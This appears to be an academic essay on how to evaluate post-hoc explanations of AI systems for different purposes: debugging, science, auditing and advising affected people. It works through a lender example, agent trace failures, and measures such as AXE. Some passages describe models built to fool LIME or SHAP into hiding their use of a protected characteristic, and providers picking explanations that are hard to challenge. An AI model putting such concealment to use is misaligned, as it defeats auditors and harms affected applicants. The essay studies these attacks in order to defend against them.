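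A lender that keeps an old system might avoid the duty for even longer. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the amended Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption for older systems includes Article 86, but it doesn't affect a customer's rights under the GDPR.

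### What logs and code leave unexplained

Someone who thinks interpretability should explain the model can accept all of this but argue that the model is the only part nobody understands. Engineers can read the code of the tools and rules, and check the logs to see what each one returned.

The late arrival in Madrid supports this reply. The missing conversion was a mistake in ordinary code, and an engineer who read that code would not need an explainer. The TAU-bench Airline results also support it, although Chaduvula and colleagues present them as evidence for studying traces. The agent in that experiment was little more than a language model with some booking tools, so when it lost track of a booking, the cause was probably in the model. An engineer could use the trace to find the step at which the agent began to rely on outdated information, but she would have to study the model to find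 out why it ignored an update it had received.

The lender's legal duty to explain its whole system doesn't mean that SHAP or any other explainer has to be able to do it. Disclosing the code does not satisfy the Court of Justice, so the lender has to explain even the rules that its engineers understand perfectly. But an engineer could write that explanation herself in two sentences.

The reply also depends on having logs to read. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed records of intermediate states or of messages between agents. Companies could solve this problem by keeping better records, without any progress in interpretability.

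Failures that arise only from the interaction of parts are harder cases. Suppose an airline's payment tool returns an error if the bank does not answer within ten seconds, although the bank may still complete the payment later. The model repeats any call that returns an error, which is sensible when a flight search fails. If the bank takes twelve seconds to complete a payment, the tool returns an error, the model calls it again, and the traveller pays twice.

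The tool followed its specification, and the model did what usually works. Changing either one would have prevented the second payment, so it would be arbitrary to name only one as the cause. Zhu and colleagues argue that a system's behaviour in such cases cannot be reduced to the sum of explanations of its components. This is true if the sum is two separate reports, since neither would mention a double payment. But anyone who knew how the tool handles delays, how the model handles errors and how long the bank took could deduce that the traveller would pay twice, and so could fully explain the failure.

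The lender's accidental majority vote was similar. Even an engineer who understood both the rule and the model would not have noticed the vote until she worked through the eight possible combinations of three facts, which takes a few minutes. But an agent that makes 100 calls, with 20 tools to choose from each time, has $20^{100}$, or about $10^{130}$, possible sequences of calls. Nobody can examine them all in advance, even with a perfect explanation of every part.

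A trace is useful here because it shows which of the possible sequences happened. An engineer can then replay the run with a single change, such as a bank that answers in nine seconds. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the second run may differ for reasons unrelated to her change. To account for this, she can keep the random choices the same or repeat each version many times. This research on the system would still be necessary even if the model were fully explained.

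Still, most of what she needs to explain the double payment is in the tool's code and the log. Post-hoc interpretation could also explain when and why the model repeats a call. Even for that, she needs to know about the system, because it determines what the model receives. Researchers who studied the model only on flight searches might have concluded that it handles errors well and never checked what it does when a payment call fails.

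## What each purpose of interpretability implies for evaluation

An engineer investigating a double payment has to consider the whole system, while a researcher studying how a network adds numbers can ignore everything outside the network. The same explainer could serve one of them well and the other badly. A fair test therefore depends on the user's purpose, which determines what an explanation must describe accurately, which inputs it must be right about, and how much the user can examine.

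| Purpose | Target | Relevant inputs | Access assumed | Does failure on added structure count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | The model's function, then the steps that cause the error | Inputs the product receives, especially those it handles badly | Weights, training data and code | Only if the fault might lie outside the model |
| Scientific study of networks | The learned computation | Natural inputs, plus interventions inside the network | Weights and activations | Only if the cause of the failure also occurs in learned networks |
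| Auditing a deployed service | The whole system's function | Anything a user could submit, however rare | Often queries alone | Yes |
| Advising an affected person | The whole system's function near her case | Changes that could really happen to her | Everything for the adviser, almost nothing for her | Yes |

An engineer debugging a model can usually read her colleagues' hand-written rules, so a bad description of them from her explainer is a minor problem compared with not knowing where the fault is. For example, an engineer whose tools covered only the model would have kept searching in the wrong place after the late arrival in Madrid.

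*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, and checking that it beats simpler options such as changing the prompt. This suits debugging, because an engineer can make the repair an explanation suggests and see whether the fault disappears. The paper also treats practical success as evidence that an explanation reflects what the model does. How good this evidence is depends on the kind of success. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical explainer would help users catch errors by highlighting punctuation whenever the model was wrong, but no engineer could use it to repair the model.

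A scientist wants to know what training produced. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability should produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, an account of how a network adds numbers should let researchers predict which sums the network will get wrong if they disable a particular unit. Researchers can first test their methods on networks whose structure they already know.

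An auditor can't ignore added structure, because a company may have put the rule she is looking for there. Rare inputs also matter more to her than to most users, because a rule that affects one applicant in a thousand may still be unlawful. Her choice of tools is limited too. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights, which companies often keep private for the powerful models that cause the most concern.

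An adviser has to explain the decision a person received, including any hand-written rule that contributed to it. The person sees only the finished explanation, so a test has to include what she concludes from it. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, recommend testing the parts of an explainer both separately and together, because an explainer can present a correct calculation in a misleading way. They cite evidence that diagrams of decision trees led people to assume the top question was the most important. *GFGE* (2026) notes that even a transparent model doesn't automatically give people what they need.

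### Scoring three explanations of the lender's system

The example of the lender with the consistency rule shows how much the choice of test matters. As before, $A$ is a default in the lender's own records, $B$ is renting, and $C$ is the same default in the credit bureau's records. The table shows how often each of three explanations gives the right decision.

| Explanation | System, all 8 inputs | System, 4 clean inputs | Model alone, 8 inputs | Right about the system's steps? |
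|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It decides by $A$" | 6 | 4 | 8 | No |
| "It takes a majority vote of $A$, $B$ and $C$" | 8 | 4 | 6 | No |
| "If $A$ and $C$ agree, it decides by $A$; otherwise it decides by $B$" | 8 | 4 | 6 | Yes |

A researcher who studies what the model learned should prefer the explanation "it decides by $A$", which is wrong about the system for two inputs but always right about the model. For an auditor, the majority vote is as good as the actual rule, because she can learn from either that renting sometimes decides a case. An engineer who wants renting to have no effect needs the actual rule, because she couldn't tell from the majority vote that she could do this by deleting one line of code.

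All three explanations are perfect on clean inputs, so testing them only on ordinary applications can't distinguish them. Adding a few unusual applications in their natural proportions would hardly help. Suppose the records disagree for 1% of applicants, and half of those applicants rent, regardless of which record shows the default. Then "it decides by $A$" is right for 99.5% of all applicants. That might be good enough for a manager who wants to forecast how many loans the lender will refuse, but not for an auditor looking for unfair treatment of renters.

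The scores also need a baseline. The explanation "It accepts everyone" is correct for 4 of the 8 inputs and, if a fifth of applicants have defaulted, for 80% of clean applications. A user may therefore learn nothing about how the lender chooses from an explanation that scores 80% on those applications.

### Advice that would change the decision

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant $(1,1,1)$ and tells her the reason was the default in its records. She shows that the entry is a mistake, and the lender deletes it, so her facts are now $(0,1,1)$. The two records disagree and she rents, so the system refuses her again.

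If the default belonged to someone with the same name and she gets it corrected everywhere, both $A$ and $C$ change, so her facts become $(0,1,0)$ and the system accepts her. So "it decides by $A$" leads to the right advice if she takes $A$ to mean the default itself, but to the wrong advice if she takes it to mean one entry in one file.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Changing any two facts would reverse this refusal, but changing only one would not. An explainer that only counts changes would therefore rate three pieces of advice as equally good, and two of them involve buying a home while correcting only one of the records. Choosing sensibly among them requires the information that one event in the world determines both $A$ and $C$, which is not in the model or the engineer's rule.

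If the default really happened, the lender should tell her that buying a home would not help. An adviser can test such statements by working out which facts a realistic change would alter, entering the new facts into the whole system, and checking the decision.

The adviser also has to check how people understand the explanation. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When they wanted to know something it did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, someone who sees that a feature lowered her score may assume she should increase that feature.

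Giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that pointed out what the current explanation could not support before offering a more suitable one. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A lender that lists contributions in its refusal letters could similarly add that the contributions are not advice about what to change.

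### What researchers test in practice

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, whose 2026 position paper calls for purpose-aware evaluation, also studied current research practice. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% claimed to formally define what they were trying to achieve, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

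The small percentages are rough. The researchers agreed with 22 of the 25 language model answers they checked, so the model's error rate could easily be as large as the 11% it reported. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanation, so the figures describe explainability research in general. They also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

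Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Four (11.8%) had run a user study, and eight (23.5%) had not tested whether their explanations were correct.

Fifteen people had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. For example, a doctor might well have rejected the true explanation of how asthma affected the pneumonia model's predictions. The most common goals, each chosen by 20 people, were to increase trust and to understand patterns in data. Those who wanted to understand patterns probably needed a test against the data as well as a better test of the explainer.

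Twenty-six of the 34 said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that people sometimes like explanations they misunderstand.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary for most purposes but not sufficient. A saliency map might correctly highlight a lesion that a radiologist has already found, without helping her with the diagnosis. They recommend that before researchers rely on an automatic score, they check whether it predicts how well people perform a particular task. They mainly criticize methods presented as useful to people, and exempt research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding.

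### Scoring explanations without ground truth

Most users have no correct explanation to compare theirs with. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called AXE for this situation. AXE is based on the assumption that a good explanation identifies the features that best predict the model's decisions.

To score the explanation of one case, AXE keeps only the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest. It finds the $k$ cases in the real data that are most similar on those features, and takes a vote among the decisions the model made about them. The explanation passes if the vote matches the model's decision about the original case. An explainer's score is the share of its explanations that pass:

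$$\mathrm{AXE} = \frac{1}{\nu} \sum_{i=1}^{\nu} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of cases, $m(x_i)$ is the model's decision about case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the result of the vote, and the bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points, one near each corner of a square, and a model whose output depends only on whether a point is on the left or the right. If an explanation names the horizontal position, the most similar points are all on the same side and their vote is correct. If it names the vertical position, the most similar points come from both sides and their vote is no better than chance.

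They also tested whether AXE could detect misleading explanations. Using Slack and colleagues' attack, they built models that based their decisions on a protected characteristic but caused LIME or SHAP to name a harmless feature. They then scored explanations that named the real feature and others that named a harmless one. AXE scored the correct explanations higher in all ten set-ups. Two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, failed to do so in 10 of 20 comparisons.

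AXE uses only real cases because Rawal and colleagues don't want a score to depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. That makes sense for predicting ordinary decisions. But $A$ and $C$ are always equal in the lender's clean data, so an explanation that names $C$ gets the same perfect score as one that names $A$, although the model never uses $C$. AXE also can't show that renting ever matters, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

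It can even give a perfect score to explanations that name an irrelevant feature. Suppose a fifth of the applicants have defaulted, renting is independent of defaulting, and $k$ is large but smaller than the number of defaulters. The lender accepts most renters and most homeowners, so a vote among people with the same value of $B$ always favours acceptance. An explainer that named renting for everyone the lender accepted and the past default for everyone it refused would score 100%, even though renting did not affect any of the lender's decisions.

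Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated a similar weakness in established tests. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximise it. They greatly increased scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. Even randomly chosen words then scored higher than explanations from established methods had scored before the manipulation. They also raised scores on a different set of tests that other researchers had designed to prevent such exploits.

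Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a model responds to texts with words missing, which may be very different from how it responds to what users write. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the measures are not suitable as benchmarks, because a benchmark is useful only if efforts to raise the score lead to real improvements. An engineer with no reason to inflate her own scores might still learn something from these tests, but a regulator should not accept the scores as evidence from a company seeking approval.

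### Why a readable explanation has to leave something out

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that if an AI system performs well in sufficiently complex environments, no explanation of it can be both readable and right about everything. Researchers who want a readable explanation of such a system therefore can't avoid choosing a purpose by trying to get everything right.

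They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. They don't try to define readability, and assume only that a readable explanation can't be too long. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, they proved that

$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L\,|e_x| + 2\log\big(L\,|e_x| + 1\big) \;\geq\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

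$Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the AI gives to $y$, so $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ is small when the AI predicts well. $|e_x|$ is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does with $x$, and $L$ is the largest number of bits needed to store a character. $C(y \mid x)$, the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. The constant $c$ is the same for every AI, input and output.

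This holds because someone could use the explanation to send $y$ to a friend who already has $x$. She would send the explanation, from which her friend's computer can calculate the AI's probabilities, and a code that picks out $y$. The higher the probability the AI assigns to $y$, the shorter the code can be. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest such program, apart from a small allowance for combining them.

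For example, suppose the shortest program for an image is a million bits long, and the AI predicts the image well enough to encode it in 200,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation for this single input needs about 800,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is at least 114,000 characters, about the length of a short book.

Randomness alone doesn't make an explanation long. An AI that imitates a thousand fair coin tosses has a very short complete explanation, because the code for the particular sequence accounts for nearly all of the complexity. The theorem matters when the relation between inputs and outputs is hard to describe briefly. Suzuki and Wang expect this of language and images, but they can't confirm it by calculation because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general. The lender's decision rule is simple enough to explain completely in one sentence.

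The result also applies to explanations of a model's internal steps, because we can treat the values inside a network as part of its output. However, it covers only completely faithful explanations. It sets no minimum length for an explanation that is wrong in even one case in a billion.

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application. If no readable explanation of a language model can be right about everything, somebody has to decide which mistakes are acceptable, and that depends on what the explanation is for.

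### When the provider and the recipient have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, such as debugging and scientific research, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a loan. An engineer gains nothing by misleading herself about her own model, but a lender that has to justify a refusal might benefit from an explanation that is hard to challenge.

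They argue that a provider can influence an explanation without falsifying anything. It can choose the explainer, the explainer's settings, the data used for comparison, and even the model, since several models may be about equally accurate. In one experiment, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a case where the predictions matched. In another, a standard model of credit risk had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

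When the lender with the consistency rule refuses the applicant $(1,1,1)$, it can likewise choose a baseline that gives renting a score of 1/3 or one that gives renting a score of zero. Both scores are correct, and a lender accused of treating renters unfairly would probably publish the score of zero.

An examiner can check whether the lender's explanations match its decisions only if she can query the system. Bordt and colleagues argue that if she can, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. She could submit all eight combinations of facts to the lender's system and would find that it accepts $(0,0,1)$ and refuses $(0,1,1)$, which proves that renting can decide a case.

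This is good advice, but it becomes harder to follow as systems grow. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and an examiner might use her own explainer to decide which ones to try. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble an explainer, as long as she designs them herself instead of leaving that to the company.

They also claim that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for its decisions. This is convincing for dividing credit among features, because even the lender's simple system has several defensible sets of scores. But not every account of the system is equally good. The lender's code compares $A$ with $C$, and an explanation that contradicted this would be false whatever the provider preferred.

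An auditor therefore needs a test that the provider can't adjust. It should include inputs that the auditor chose and the provider doesn't know in advance. The dispute matters less for debugging and science, where Bordt and colleagues still consider post-hoc explanations useful.

### Whether any method could pass

If the purpose determines the test, someone could defend a bad explainer by inventing a purpose that suits it. The remedy, as with the excuse about added structure, is to choose the purpose and the test before anyone sees the results.

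*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a useful way to do this, in which researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure error. For an audit of the lender, the questions could be what it decides for each of the eight inputs, the allowed explanations could be one-sentence rules, and the error could be the number of decisions a rule predicts incorrectly. The rule "It decides by $A$" then has an error of two, and nobody can reduce it by redefining the task.

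*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the large number of comparisons appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper describes similar results in AI, where many methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of an untrained language model to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

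Researchers should therefore run the same method on a randomised network and check that it does clearly better on the trained one. Some methods fail this check, which rules them out for any purpose that concerns what a network learned. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method can do better on the trained network and still describe it wrongly.

Testing explanations separately for each purpose is also stricter in one respect than giving them a single general score, because success at one purpose doesn't count towards another. "It decides by $A$" passes as an account of the model but not of the system. The majority vote passes the audit but wouldn't adequately guide an engineer who wants to change the code. An explainer advertised for debugging, auditing and advice would have to pass three different tests.

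A developer can still choose an easy purpose and test for it honestly. This does no harm if she makes claims only about that purpose, since an auditor with a different purpose can then see that nobody has tested the explainer for it. The people who will rely on the explanations for a particular use should choose the test for that use. The applicant, for example, would want to know whether following the lender's advice would get her the loan.
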